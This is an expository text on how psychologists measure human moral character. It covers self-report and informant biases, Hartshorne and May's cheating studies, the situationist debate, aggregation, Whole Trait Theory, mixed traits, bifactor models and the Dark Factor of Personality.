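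How researchers ask the question may affect the size of this bias. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) had people either predict how others would see their public good deeds or judge somebody else's. In two of their studies, participants expected their own deeds to be seen as more principled and less concerned with reputation than other participants judged somebody else's to be. The difference disappeared when the same people made both judgements side by side. But Sedikides's prisoners also compared themselves directly with others, so direct comparison probably doesn't always remove the bias.

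### When better people give themselves lower scores

If everyone exaggerated equally, self-reports would still put people in the right order. Suppose Ruth deserves a 4 on a ten-point scale of fairness and another pharmacy manager deserves a 7. If both add two points, they report 6 and 9, and the fairer manager still scores higher. But suppose Ruth adds four points because she doesn't think favouring friends is unfair, and the other manager adds none because he worries about every shift he assigns. Ruth then reports an 8 and he reports a 7, a reversal that Sun and Schwitzgebel call a rating inversion. Recruiting more participants would not correct such errors if less fair people generally exaggerated more.

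They suggest several ways inversions could arise. Admitting one's faults without becoming defensive may itself require good character, and noticing them may require moral knowledge. Someone who knows little about sexism may consider themselves entirely free of it, while someone who knows more, and is less sexist as a result, may notice traces of it in themselves. Better people may also hold themselves to higher standards, and humble people may be reluctant to praise themselves.

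This is partly conjecture, as Sun and Schwitzgebel acknowledge. The prisoner study makes it more plausible but does not show it, because the prisoners compared themselves with an imagined average person. Showing an inversion would require self-ratings from both groups and independent evidence of how moral each group was. In the cheating experiments of Heck and colleagues, people who scored higher on Honesty-Humility were less likely to be willing to lie for money, which suggests that inversions are not typical for honesty. They may be more common for broad questions like "How moral are you?", where people can more easily apply different standards.

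### Knowing someone and liking them

Acquaintances have less reason to protect a person's self-image than the person does, and they judge visible conduct instead of good intentions. Under Simine Vazire's 2010 model, other people should therefore judge a trait better than the person does if it is highly desirable and easy to observe. Compassion fits this description better than honesty does, because to notice a lie, an observer has to know the truth and recognise that the person is misrepresenting it.

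Informants also see only part of a person's life. Ruth's friends at the pharmacy know that she is generous to them, the night staff know who gets the night shifts, and her family may know nothing about the rota. If a researcher asked Ruth to name people who know her well, she would probably name her friends. Sun and Schwitzgebel report that people tend to select informants who think well of them, and that informants' ratings are on average even more positive than self-ratings.

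This makes good informants hard to find. Wessels and colleagues (2020), whose research Sun and Schwitzgebel discuss, found that informants who knew a person better gave more accurate and less flattering ratings, while those who liked the person more gave less accurate and more flattering ones. The ideal informant would therefore know someone well without particularly liking them. Most of us have few acquaintances like that, because we tend to spend time with people we like. The night staff may come closest in Ruth's case, although people can also have reasons to rate a manager too harshly.

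Some informants who have an accurate impression of a person will not want to report it. They may worry that the person will find out, or feel that it is mean to criticise someone they know. If informants with unfavourable opinions are more likely to decline, the ratings researchers collect will be too positive.

Using several informants helps with some of these problems. If informants make independent errors of similar size, averaging four ratings halves the typical error. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all four share. Friends and couples tend to resemble one another, so someone with low moral standards may have informants with low standards too. Sun and Schwitzgebel give the extreme example of a Nazi whose informants are other Nazis. They recommend choosing informants from different relationships, such as a friend, a partner and a coworker, and using the same combination for everyone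 in a study. This is often impractical because not everyone has a partner or a coworker.

### What self-ratings and informants' ratings share

People's ratings of themselves only partly agree with their informants' ratings. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, separated the shared and distinctive parts in two samples totalling 458 participants. They called what the two sets of ratings had in common *shared moral character*, what was distinctive about the self-ratings *moral identity*, and what was distinctive about the informants' ratings *moral reputation*. The analysis also allowed for raters' habits of giving generally favourable answers and of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, both of which distort ratings.

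Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, describes two samples, the first of 266 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga. Shared moral character, the overlap between the students' own views and their informants' views, accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in their moral ratings, moral identity for about a quarter and moral reputation for much less. The overlap was also small in the second sample, 192 participants recruited from the community and McGill University. The tendency to give favourable answers had a strong influence in both samples.

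People high in shared moral character tended to be more conscientious, score higher on Honesty-Humility and be more respected by others. In the second study, they also gave more in a public goods game, where each player decides how much money to put into a common fund. People high in moral identity endorsed various moral values more strongly, and those high in moral reputation valued loyalty less. Agreeableness was the only trait clearly related to all three.

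The results suggest that researchers interested in conduct should pay most attention to what people and their informants agree on. This agreement is not the same as a person's actual moral character. Informants learn much of what they know about a person from that person, so both may make the same mistake. The results also measure conduct only by how much people gave away in one game.

Pringle and colleagues also found that moral identity was related to people's values. Mere noise should not be, so it is hard to treat the disagreement between self-ratings and informants' ratings as only error. Someone who cares strongly about loyalty and authority may rate themselves highly because they live up to those values, while a friend who does not share them barely notices that they do.

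### Watching what people do

Direct observation does not rely on anyone's opinion. Laboratory cheating tasks are the most controlled example, since everyone faces the same temptation under the same conditions. Researchers cannot identify individual liars from a private coin toss, but they can easily detect a false report in versions where they know how the coin landed. In both versions, the victim is normally the experimenter or an anonymous stranger and the stakes are a few euros, so it is uncertain how much either reveals about lying to a spouse or an employer.

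Games in which people can give money away have a similar problem. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study by Carlson and Crockett (2024) in which 47% of online workers named financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus payment instead of donating it. Some of them were unemployed or struggling to pay medical bills. A researcher who counted keeping the money as selfish would have misjudged many of these workers.

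Audio sampling records people in ordinary life. For one or two weeks, participants carry an Electronically Activated Recorder, which records short snippets, for example 30 seconds every 10 minutes, or 48 minutes of a 16-hour day. Listeners then note specific acts, such as showing sympathy, offering help, criticising or being condescending.

These recordings can contradict questionnaires. Mexicans rate themselves as less sociable than Americans do, but recordings of daily life have shown that Mexicans are more sociable. This is probably because people compare themselves with others in their own country, and a talkative Mexican may know many people who talk more. Sociability is not a moral trait, but the same kind of comparison could distort self-ratings of kindness.

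People still have to judge the recordings, and even teams of three or four listeners often agree only modestly about what they heard. The method also suits some traits much better than others, because listeners can often hear sympathy but usually cannot tell a lie from any other statement. It would probably capture how Ruth speaks to patients but miss what she does with the rota.

Records do not depend on memory or a listener's interpretation. Bank transactions can show that someone gave $2,000 to charity in a year, which is much more definite than agreeing that one is "helpful and unselfish". Researchers have also used purchase records to study meat-eating and conviction records to study crime. But records usually don't show why the person acted or how much of a sacrifice it was. The donor may have been rich or wanted status, and many vegetarians avoid meat mainly for their health.

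### Why one act says little

Suppose that compassionate people stop to help in 60% of the situations where they could, and less compassionate people in 40%. If half the population is compassionate, seeing someone help once should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that the person is compassionate only from 50% to 60%. The result is similar whenever both kinds of people often help and often don't.

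Some acts are more informative, but they tend to be rare or hidden. An observer could learn a lot from seeing someone donate a kidney to a stranger or kill a person, but most people never do either, so researchers cannot use these acts to distinguish between ordinary people. Tax evasion and infidelity are more common, but people conceal them, and investigating them could be an unethical invasion of privacy.

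A single task could be a misleading measure of general moral character. In *Altruism Behind Bars*, Gummerum and Hanoch (2012) had 50 male inmates and 50 other people of similar age play the dictator game, and the inmates behaved more altruistically. It is more cautious to conclude that the inmates were more generous in this situation than that they were better people. The result also makes prisoners' descriptions of themselves as generous a little less implausible.

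Observing several different acts of compassion gives better evidence of a compassionate disposition than observing one, although how much better depends on how consistently people behave. It is weaker evidence of overall moral character, because someone could comfort friends, help strangers and give to charity while lying regularly at work, and observing more acts of compassion would not reveal the lying.

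### Choosing a source for a claim

Self-reports are the right source for claims about how people see themselves. For these claims, bias is not necessarily a measurement error. If members of one group rate their own morality higher than members of another group rate theirs, self-flattery may explain the difference, but the questionnaire has still correctly recorded how they see themselves. Self-reports are also hard to replace for measuring motives, which observers can only guess at. They are least suitable when people would gain from exaggerating.

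Informant reports suit claims about reputation and about traits that acquaintances can readily observe. Neither self-reports nor informant reports are enough on their own to show that someone actually has a trait. That claim is strongest when self-reports, reports from informants in different parts of the person's life, and several observed acts all agree. When they disagree, the researcher has to find out why before averaging them, because a person may behave differently with friends than with subordinates.

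The best way to test a claim about one kind of behaviour is usually to observe that behaviour. Sun and Schwitzgebel give the example of whether philosophy teaching leads students to eat less meat. Researchers can answer this from food purchases without deciding whether the students have become more compassionate or morally better. Similarly, the hospital can find out whether Ruth shares out the weekends evenly by checking the rota for who worked them, without measuring her character.

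## How consistently people show a moral trait

Ruth reports her dispensing errors and records her hours correctly. If honesty is one of her traits, she should also be honest where nobody at the hospital sees her, for example on her tax return or in a card game. Psychologists call this cross-situational consistency, which is how far people keep their rank order on a behaviour from one kind of situation to another. Stability means behaving the same way whenever the same kind of situation recurs. If Ruth reported every dispensing error for twenty years but cheated at cards every Friday, her behaviour would be stable but not consistent across situations.

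### Hartshorne and May's tests of schoolchildren

The best-known early study of consistency, the Character Education Inquiry, grew out of a dispute about teaching. By the end of the 1920s, most American school systems required some form of character education, according to a dissertation by Fairchild (2006). Teachers generally assumed that a child who learned to be honest in class would be honest elsewhere. The psychologist Mark May doubted this. He and Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, directed the five-year project to measure what children actually did.

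*Studies in Deceit* (1928), the first volume of their results, drew on 10,865 pupils, most of them in the fifth to eighth grades. Each pupil spent about four hours on the tests. The pupils came from 23 groups, including private schools, a village school and an orphanage.

Hartshorne and May gave children a chance to deceive someone, apparently without risk, and recorded what they did. In one method, pupils took a vocabulary test and handed in their papers, which the researchers secretly copied. At a later lesson, the pupils got their papers back and marked them with an answer key while the supervisor paid no attention. The researchers then compared the papers with the copies to find any improved answers.

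In another test, children were given a box of puzzles containing a dime, which seemed to belong to a puzzle they did not have to solve. The researchers numbered the boxes by seat, so they knew who returned a box without its dime. A third test asked children to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of succeeding three times in a row without looking was 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeped. Children could also cheat in athletic contests, party games and homework, and the researchers measured lying partly by asking them whether they had cheated.

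The results were not very consistent. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, reports an average correlation of about .20 between pairs of the Inquiry's behavioural tests, which covered helpfulness and self-control as well as honesty. If scores on two tests follow bell curves, a correlation of .20 means that a child in the more honest half of the group on one test has about a 56% chance of being in the more honest half on the other, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

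Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait, and that both depend on the situation. They claimed to have measured deception only in the types of situation they had studied. May attributed their findings to children learning specific habits, which carry over only between situations that have something in common.

Croom cites later analyses of the same data, including Roger Burton's *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), suggesting that the children behaved more consistently than Hartshorne and May had thought. Croom adds that behaviour is less consistent in childhood than in adolescence or adulthood, so the figure of .20 may be too low for adults. But if one general disposition to be honest accounted for all the correlations of .20, it would explain only a fifth of the variation in a typical test. The rest would come from the particular situation,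 other traits and chance.

### From low consistency to doubts about character

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel extended such doubts to personality research in general. Mischel (2009) recalled that the book distressed his colleagues because he had blamed the field's disappointing results on wrong assumptions as well as bad methods. The view that situations explain behaviour better than broad traits do became known as situationism.

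Mischel thought that people are consistent in some ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes his 1973 complaint that readers had taken his book to deny this. He thought that psychologists should look for consistency in "if-then" patterns. At a summer camp, he and his colleagues recorded how aggressive children were in different situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average but differ in what provoked them. Similarly, Ruth might be fair in every situation involving patients and unfair in every situation involving her friends, which would be a consistent pattern even though she is not consistently fair.

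About thirty years after Mischel's book, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used situationist research against the idea that people commonly have virtues and vices. Their target was what Doris calls global traits, which people show reliably both when a situation recurs and across very different situations. Their argument, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, has four steps:

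1. If most people had global virtues such as compassion, or global vices such as cruelty, they would act accordingly in most situations where the trait matters.
2. Suitable experiments would then reveal this.
3. In the experiments, small and morally irrelevant changes in the situation greatly alter what most people do.
4. Therefore, most people do not have these virtues or vices.

Their evidence came mainly from research on helping.

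| Experiment | Situation | Percentage who helped |
|---|---|---|
| Isen and Levin (1972): a stranger drops papers near a payphone | Caller has just found a dime | 88% |
| | No dime | 4% |
| Latané and Rodin (1969): a woman cries out in pain in the next room | Participant is alone | 70% |
| | Participant is with a stranger who does nothing | 7% |
| Darley and Batson (1973): trainee ministers pass a man slumped in an alley | Little hurry | 63% |
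| | Moderate hurry | 45% |
| | Great hurry | 10% |

They also cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this. In the version published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest level.

Doris accepted that a few people might be virtuous, and neither he nor Harman claimed that these experiments prove virtue impossible. Both were willing to accept local traits, which cover only narrow types of situation. Harman sometimes went further, writing that "there is no empirical basis for the existence of character traits". This is too strong because, as Croom points out, a correlation of .20 is still some consistency, and some of the trainee ministers stopped to help even when they were in a great hurry.

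The experiments vary in quality. The dime study had only 41 participants, and other researchers have had trouble replicating it. Philpot and colleagues (2019) watched security camera recordings of 219 aggressive incidents in public places and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. This figure is not directly comparable to the 7% in the laboratory because the two measure different things. On average, about 16 bystanders were present at each incident and 3.76 of them intervened, so most did nothing.

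A more important limitation is that the helping experiments compared different people. Each trainee minister walked past the man once, either in a hurry or not. The results therefore show that hurry affects how many people help, but not whether it changes who is more helpful than whom. Perhaps the 10% who stopped in a great hurry were the most compassionate students, who would also have stopped with time to spare. Hurry would then have made everyone less likely to help while leaving their rank order the same.

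Harman and Doris could reply that rank order is irrelevant to their argument, which concerns whether people meet a standard. If a compassionate person would stop for a man groaning in an alley even when late for an appointment, most of the students in a great hurry fell short of that standard, however they ranked. Psychologists who defend traits usually ask instead whether people differ from one another consistently.

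The first step of the argument also needs qualification, because one failure to help does not show that someone lacks compassion, just as one lie does not make an honest person dishonest. Critics suggest that some participants had compassion but gave priority to another apparent virtue, such as obedience in Milgram's experiments. But when 90% of people in a situation do nothing, it is hard to treat their failures to help as exceptions.

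Harman and Doris thought their conclusion was a serious problem for Aristotelian virtue ethics. Defenders of virtue ethics most often answer that virtue is rare, as Aristotle believed. This answer defends the ethical theory, but it does little to help a psychologist who wants to measure differences in honesty among ordinary people.

### Adding up many acts

Researchers can measure a moral trait more reliably through aggregation, which means combining many observations into one score. A single act reflects a person's traits, but also their mood, the setting and luck. Averaging many acts partly cancels out these other influences. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* similarly notes that someone's average level of shyness is easier to predict than how shy they will be at a given moment.

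Psychologists calculate the benefit with the Spearman-Brown formula. If a researcher adds up k tests, and each pair of tests correlates at r, the reliability of the total is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the total of k tests and the total of another k tests of the same kind. The Spearman–Brown formula is named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who worked on measuring mental abilities. Brown's paper was *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities* (1910).

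The formula follows from counting pairs of tests, assuming every test has a variance (a measure of how much scores differ) of 1. The total of k tests has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each test adds 1 and each pair adds 2r. Two separate totals have a covariance (a measure of how much they vary together) of k²r, because each of the k tests in one total correlates at r with each of the k tests in the other. Dividing k²r by k + k(k − 1)r gives the formula.

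In the Inquiry, r = .20, so one test has a reliability of .20. For nine tests, the formula gives (9 × .20) / (1 + 8 × .20) = 1.8 / 2.6, or about .69. For sixteen tests, it gives 3.2 / 4 = .80. A child in the more honest half of the group on one set of sixteen tests would have about an 80% chance of being in the more honest half on another set, compared with 56% for single tests. Combining many tests can therefore produce quite a reliable ranking, even when the correlations between them look too low to support a trait.

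But even a reliable average does not let us predict single acts well. The table's last column gives the expected correlation between a total and one further test, which is the square root of the product of r and the total's reliability.

| Tests in the total | Correlation with another total of the same size | Correlation with one further test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 4 | .50 | .32 |
| 9 | .69 | .37 |
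| 16 | .80 | .40 |
| 36 | .90 | .42 |

However many tests the researcher adds, the correlation in the last column cannot rise above √.20, or about .45, at which point the total would account for only a fifth of the variation in a single test. A hospital that had observed Ruth's honesty on many occasions could predict fairly well how she would compare with other pharmacists over the next year, but much less well whether she would tell the truth in an awkward conversation tomorrow. Aggregation therefore shows that people do differ consistently, but the situationists' point about individual acts still holds.

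Total scores from the Inquiry can also predict children's reputations outside the tests. Croom reports that total scores for helpfulness correlated at .61 with the children's reputation among teachers and classmates, much higher than the typical correlation between two tests. But this result concerns helpfulness, so it is not direct evidence that honesty is consistent. The teachers and classmates also saw the children mainly at school.

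To show that a broad trait exists, a researcher needs to sample different kinds of situation as well as many acts. Hartshorne and May's methods provided 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. A total across these would mostly measure honesty in class, and a child who cheated only at games could still get a good score. If the classroom tests correlated strongly with one another, the total would be reliable, but it would measure a narrower trait than general honesty, possibly one that Doris would call local.

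### A trait as a pattern of moments

In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, the psychologist William Fleeson argues that situationists and trait psychologists are both right. In his view, momentary behaviour varies a great deal and traits predict it only weakly, as situationists claim, but traits predict long-term trends very well, as trait psychologists claim.

Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. A state is how honest, talkative or kind someone is at a particular time, and the distribution is how often they are in each state. To measure it, researchers ask participants to describe their current behaviour several times a day, often for a few weeks. Participants might rate from 1 to 7 how well a word such as "talkative" describes what they are doing.

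The distribution of a person's ratings contains information that the average leaves out. If two pharmacists each rate their own honesty 70 times, and the first gives 63 sevens and seven threes while the second gives 42 sevens and 28 sixes, both average 6.6. The first is usually completely honest but occasionally quite dishonest, while the second is never far from complete honesty, a difference that would matter to most employers.

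Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher (2009) combined studies of this type with more than 800 participants. They found that people's behaviour varied widely from moment to moment, but their average levels stayed consistent. An extravert is often quiet and an introvert is sometimes boisterous, but over several weeks the extravert is more outgoing on average. These studies measured general personality traits, so the findings may not apply to moral ones. Peter Meindl, Fleeson and colleagues (2015) repeatedly measured moral behaviour and thoughts, and concluded that people differ consistently in these too.

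Whole Trait Theory, which Fleeson developed with Eranda Jayawickreme, adds to this description the claim that people's goals, beliefs and interpretations of a situation produce their momentary states. On the state scale of Reynolds and colleagues, for example, people reported being less truthful when they were trying to avoid blame or leave a conversation. Someone who often wants to avoid blame would then have more untruthful moments, and so be less truthful on average.

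The theory needs this second part to explain behaviour. If honesty were only a distribution of honest and dishonest moments, saying that Ruth reported an error because she is honest would be circular, since her honesty would only summarise such reports, as a formative construct does. A stable goal, such as wanting patients to know what they have taken, could cause her to report errors. However, researchers find goals and interpretations much harder to measure than behaviour, so the explanatory part has less support than the descriptive part.

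Repeated measurement of moral behaviour also has particular problems. It usually relies on self-reports, so people who always flatter themselves can seem to behave consistently. Serious dishonesty is rare, so a few weeks of ratings may provide a lot of information about small evasions but almost none about fraud.

### Mixed character

Even a perfectly measured distribution would not show whether someone is virtuous. The philosopher Christian Miller argues that most people's moral traits are what he calls mixed traits, which affect behaviour across many kinds of situation but are not good enough to be virtues or bad enough to be vices.

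His argument depends on the idea that virtues and vices have thresholds. In the unpublished conference paper *Aristotle, Contemporary Psychology, and the Space between Virtue and Vice*, Miller (2015) says that a trait must meet certain moral standards to count as a virtue. Honesty, for example, requires a person to reliably refrain from cheating. Among people who meet the standard, some can still be more honest than others.

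Miller thinks research on helping shows that most people fall between the thresholds. In one experiment, 71% of participants agreed to help an injured classmate after thinking about her with empathy, compared with 33% of a control group. They seem to have helped mainly for her sake, which one would not expect of callous people. In another experiment, some shoppers believed they had just broken a stranger's camera. Soon afterwards, 55% of them told another shopper that her bag was leaking sweets, compared with 15% of those who had no reason to feel guilty. Miller suspects they helped mostly to relieve their guilt. He thinks people in the experiment with the woman crying out next door held back partly because they feared embarrassment.

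On Miller's account, the same person may act out of empathy, guilt or embarrassment on different days. Aristotle's four familiar types of character therefore fit people badly. These are virtuous people, vicious people, continent people, who want to do wrong but resist, and incontinent people, who know what is right but give in. Miller claims that many people act in all four ways over a month or a year, even within a single area such as helping.

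Miller's evidence has the same limitation as Harman and Doris's. The experiments he describes compare groups, and his graphs show a year of a fictional man's behaviour. He therefore mostly infers how much a real person's behaviour varies. His main example for cheating is also weak. In a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar and colleagues, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not seem to cheat, while people who had recalled books from school did. Many laboratories jointly repeated the experiment in 2018 and did not find the effect.

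Miller agrees with Harman and Doris on the conclusion they cared about most, that most people lack the traditional virtues, but he disagrees about what people have instead. Doris thinks of character as a collection of local traits, such as honesty in the courtroom or honesty in the bar. Miller thinks that broader dispositions, such as the wish to relieve guilt, operate in many settings and produce behaviour that only looks disorganised. Researchers could test these views by following the same people through many settings. If Miller is right, someone whom guilt makes more helpful in a shop should also tend to become more helpful when they feel guilty at work or at home. If each setting had its own unrelated pattern, the evidence would favour local traits.

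A stable rank order doesn't show whether anyone meets Miller's thresholds. Suppose that every month Ruth tells five serious lies, one colleague tells ten and another tells twenty. The ranking is perfectly consistent and Ruth is always the most honest of the three, but she still tells a serious lie about once a week. Questionnaires such as those for Honesty-Humility have a similar limitation, because researchers usually interpret a high score by comparing it with other people's. To argue that Ruth has the virtue of honesty, researchers would need to know how often she deceives people, how much harm it does and why she does it. They would also have to decide how much a person can deceive others and still count as honest, which can't be determined from correlations.

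## Whether moral traits share a common factor

Suppose the hospital has established that Ruth is honest. If honest people also tend to be compassionate, fair and loyal, her honesty is some evidence that she is fair, so her unfair rota is a little surprising. If these traits are unrelated, her honesty doesn't help predict whether she will share out weekend shifts fairly.

An employer who checks references for honesty and hopes that honest applicants will also be kind is assuming that moral traits share a common factor. A researcher who expects a general moral character score to reflect a single disposition makes the same assumption. Both need to know whether moral traits correlate, how strongly, and whether the correlations come from the people rated or from the raters.

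### The bifactor model

The bifactor model divides each trait score into a general part, a specific part and error. The general part reflects a factor common to all the traits, and the specific part belongs to one trait alone. For a standardised score, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the model is

score = λG + specific part + error

G is the person's level on the general factor, also standardised. The loading, λ, is the correlation between the trait score and G. The model assumes that the parts of a trait score are uncorrelated with one another, and that the specific parts of different traits are also uncorrelated. Under this model, Ruth could have an average level of G, a specific part that raises her honesty and another that lowers her fairness.

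Omega hierarchical is the share of a total score's variance that is due to the general factor, G. Suppose a researcher adds up six standardised traits, each with a loading of .6 on G. The total then contains 6 × .6 = 3.6 units of G, which have a variance of 3.6² = 12.96. G accounts for .6² = .36 of each trait's variance, and the remaining .64 from each of the six traits adds 3.84. Omega hierarchical is therefore 12.96 / (12.96 + 3.84), or about .77.

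| Loading of each trait | Correlation between any two traits | Variance of the total due to G | Remaining variance | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .6 | .36 | 12.96 | 3.84 | .77 |
| .3 | .09 | 3.24 | 5.46 | .37 |

With loadings of .6, G accounts for only 36% of the variation in each trait, including honesty, even though omega is .77. If scores follow bell curves, someone in the more honest half of the population has about a 62% chance of also being in the fairer half, so people like Ruth would be common.

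Omega also rises with the number of traits, just as reliability rises with the number of tests. A total score across twenty traits that each load only .3 on G would have an omega of about .66, even though any two traits would correlate at .09. A high omega therefore justifies treating the total mainly as a measure of G, but not inferring one trait from another.

Researchers need several questions about each trait, or several raters, to separate the trait's specific part from error. If people's answers to different honesty questions are still correlated after accounting for G, the remaining correlation is specific to honesty and not just error. Bifactor models are very flexible and often fit data with a different structure, so a good fit is only weak evidence that a general moral disposition exists.

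### Six traits rated by people and their acquaintances

Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, had students and community members rate themselves on six moral traits. Friends, relatives and other acquaintances rated them on the same traits. The analysis covered 173 people and 493 informants.

The questionnaire had 41 statements on six scales, which measured fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance (self-restraint), moral concern and general morality, but not loyalty. The fairness scale included the statement "Treats everyone in a similar way", so Ruth's night staff could use it to report her favouritism, which the HEXACO Fairness facet would largely miss.

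In the self-ratings, all the traits correlated positively. The weakest correlation was .17, between compassion and temperance, and honesty correlated at .46 with compassion and .57 with fairness. A single factor accounted for 57% of the variance. Two of the scales, moral concern and general morality, measure being moral in general, so some common factor was almost guaranteed. But the four narrower traits still correlated at about .42 on average, which is what loadings of .65 on a single factor would produce.

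Helzer and colleagues separated what the traits share from what is specific to each in a way similar to a bifactor model, though they did not fit one. They removed from each trait whatever the other five could predict, then tested whether raters agreed on what was left. The table gives the correlations between raters.

| Trait | Self and informant | Self and informant, specific part | Two informants | Two informants, specific part |
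|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six combined | .36 | – | .24 | – |
| Fairness | .30 | .18 | .20 | .15 |
| Honesty | .20 | .14 | .09 | .04 |
| Compassion | .15 | .07 | .22 | .11 |
| Temperance | .42 | .32 | .35 | .23 |
| Moral concern | .28 | .02 | .21 | .02 |
| General morality | .26 | .17 | .15 | −.01 |

Raters agreed to some extent on who was more moral overall. They also agreed on people's fairness and temperance beyond this overall judgment. This additional agreement appeared both between self-ratings and informants' ratings and among informants. For honesty and compassion, it was reliable in only one of the two comparisons. Removing what the traits had in common reduced agreement on individual traits by roughly half on average.

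The low figures for honesty may be partly due to the scale's low reliability, because the self-ratings of honesty had an alpha of only .52. Lies are also hard for an acquaintance to detect. Agreement tended to be higher for statements that five graduate students rated as more observable, and lower for those they rated as more socially desirable.

Helzer and colleagues also compared profiles, meaning each person's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the four narrower traits. The average correlation between a person's own profile and an informant's was .73. Much of this agreement arises because almost everyone gets high ratings for compassion and lower ones for temperance. After the researchers subtracted the average profile, the correlation was .32, and the correlation between informants was .30. So acquaintances can to some extent recognise a combination like Ruth's, with high honesty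 and low fairness relative to the person's other traits.

On the combined score, two informants' ratings of the same person correlated at .36 for community members but only .08 for students. The students' informants included parents, friends from home and friends from college, who had known them at different ages and in different settings. This might explain the weaker agreement, but it also suggests that agreement depends on informants having seen similar behaviour.

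### Could a favourable opinion produce the factor?

Raters who like someone may rate everything about that person favourably. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it could produce a general factor even if honest people were no more compassionate than anyone else.

Suppose that the six traits are uncorrelated, but that some people describe themselves favourably on every question and others do not. If this habit accounts for 36% of the variance in each self-rating, any two ratings will correlate at .36 and omega hierarchical will be .77, as in the first row of the earlier table. The "general factor" would then be a style of answering, and no analysis of these six self-ratings alone could distinguish it from a factor shared by the traits themselves.

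A second rater helps because one person's habit of giving favourable answers does not make another person agree. If all raters were equally generous, their generosity would not affect the correlations. A halo could create false agreement only if particular people and their informants shared it. For example, Ruth and her friends might all think highly of her in every respect, while another manager and his friends all think poorly of him, for reasons unrelated to morality.

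Helzer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking informants how much they liked the person and enjoyed spending time with them. Controlling for the answers barely changed agreement on the combined score or the separate traits. For the combined score, agreement between people and their informants stayed at .36, and agreement between informants rose from .24 to .28.

This is fairly good evidence that liking did not produce the agreement. However, the participants had chosen their own informants, and if nearly all the informants liked the participants they rated, there was little variation in liking to control for.

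The test also does not establish how large the general factor is. The 57% figure came from self-ratings, and the researchers controlled for informants' liking only when they analysed agreement between raters. Pringle and colleagues, who separated shared from distinctive views of people's morality, found that a tendency to give favourable answers strongly influenced the ratings. So 57% is probably too high, even if part of the common factor is genuine.

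Informants may also repeat what people say about themselves. Helzer and colleagues reply that people would promote themselves most on highly desirable qualities, yet raters agreed less on those. But the more desirable qualities were also harder to observe, which could explain the lower agreement equally well.

A stricter test would compare different traits across different raters. If people who call themselves honest tend to have friends who call them compassionate, neither rater's general habits alone can explain the correlation. Adding observed behaviour would make the test stricter still, because a shared opinion of someone cannot change whether they return a lost wallet.

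### A common core of dark traits

Psychologists have looked for a general factor in bad qualities as well as good ones. "Dark" traits include psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all dark traits are versions of one disposition, the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They define it as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. One such belief is that mistreated people have usually brought it on themselves.

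The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares D to the general factor of intelligence, which Charles Spearman proposed because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A person's D may show mainly as narcissism or psychopathy, or as a mixture.

Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler estimated D with a bifactor model of nine dark traits, in which every questionnaire item loaded on both D and a factor for its own trait. At first, researchers had to measure D by giving people a separate questionnaire for each trait. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) used samples totalling more than 165,000 people to select scales of 70, 35 and 16 items that measure D directly.

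D is relevant to whether honest people are compassionate because it covers both deceitfulness and callousness. If one disposition contributes to both, people who deceive others should also tend to care less about hurting them. But D is a factor of vices, so a low score does not establish virtue. Someone who never exploits or hurts anyone can score very low and still do nothing for a stranger in need.

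### Is D more than low Honesty-Humility?

Critics doubt that psychologists need D. In 2018, Gordon Hodson and colleagues reported that Honesty-Humility shared up to 90% of its variance (a correlation of about −.95) with what the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy have in common. They concluded that the common part of the triad is almost entirely the low end of Honesty-Humility. If they are right, the HEXACO inventory already measures the dark core, and a new name for it only adds confusion.

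The proponents of D replied in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility* (Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues, 2021), which reports four studies with more than 2,500 participants in total. In the first two, D and low Honesty-Humility correlated at .80 and .87 after the analysis allowed for measurement error. Across all four, they shared about 66% of their variance.

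The figures of 90% and 66% are compatible because Hodson and colleagues analysed what three dark traits have in common, while Horsten and colleagues analysed D, which they estimated from nine traits. Honesty-Humility could well cover less of the common core once sadism and spitefulness are added. People low in Honesty-Humility will harm others for money or status, whereas D also includes paying to harm someone, as in the item about giving up a small sum to see a disliked classmate fail an exam.

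Horsten and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for prediction. In their first study, 1,261 German adults completed the questionnaires in 2014, and 470 of them completed the dark trait scales again about four years later. To make each prediction fair, the researchers left the predicted trait's own items out of D.

D correlated at .66 with later spitefulness, compared with .48 for low Honesty-Humility, and also predicted psychopathy and egoism more strongly. Low Honesty-Humility better predicted a grandiose form of narcissism (.50, compared with .37 for D), and the two predicted entitlement equally well. On average, adding D to Honesty-Humility explained another 14% of the variance in the later traits, while adding Honesty-Humility to D explained another 7%.

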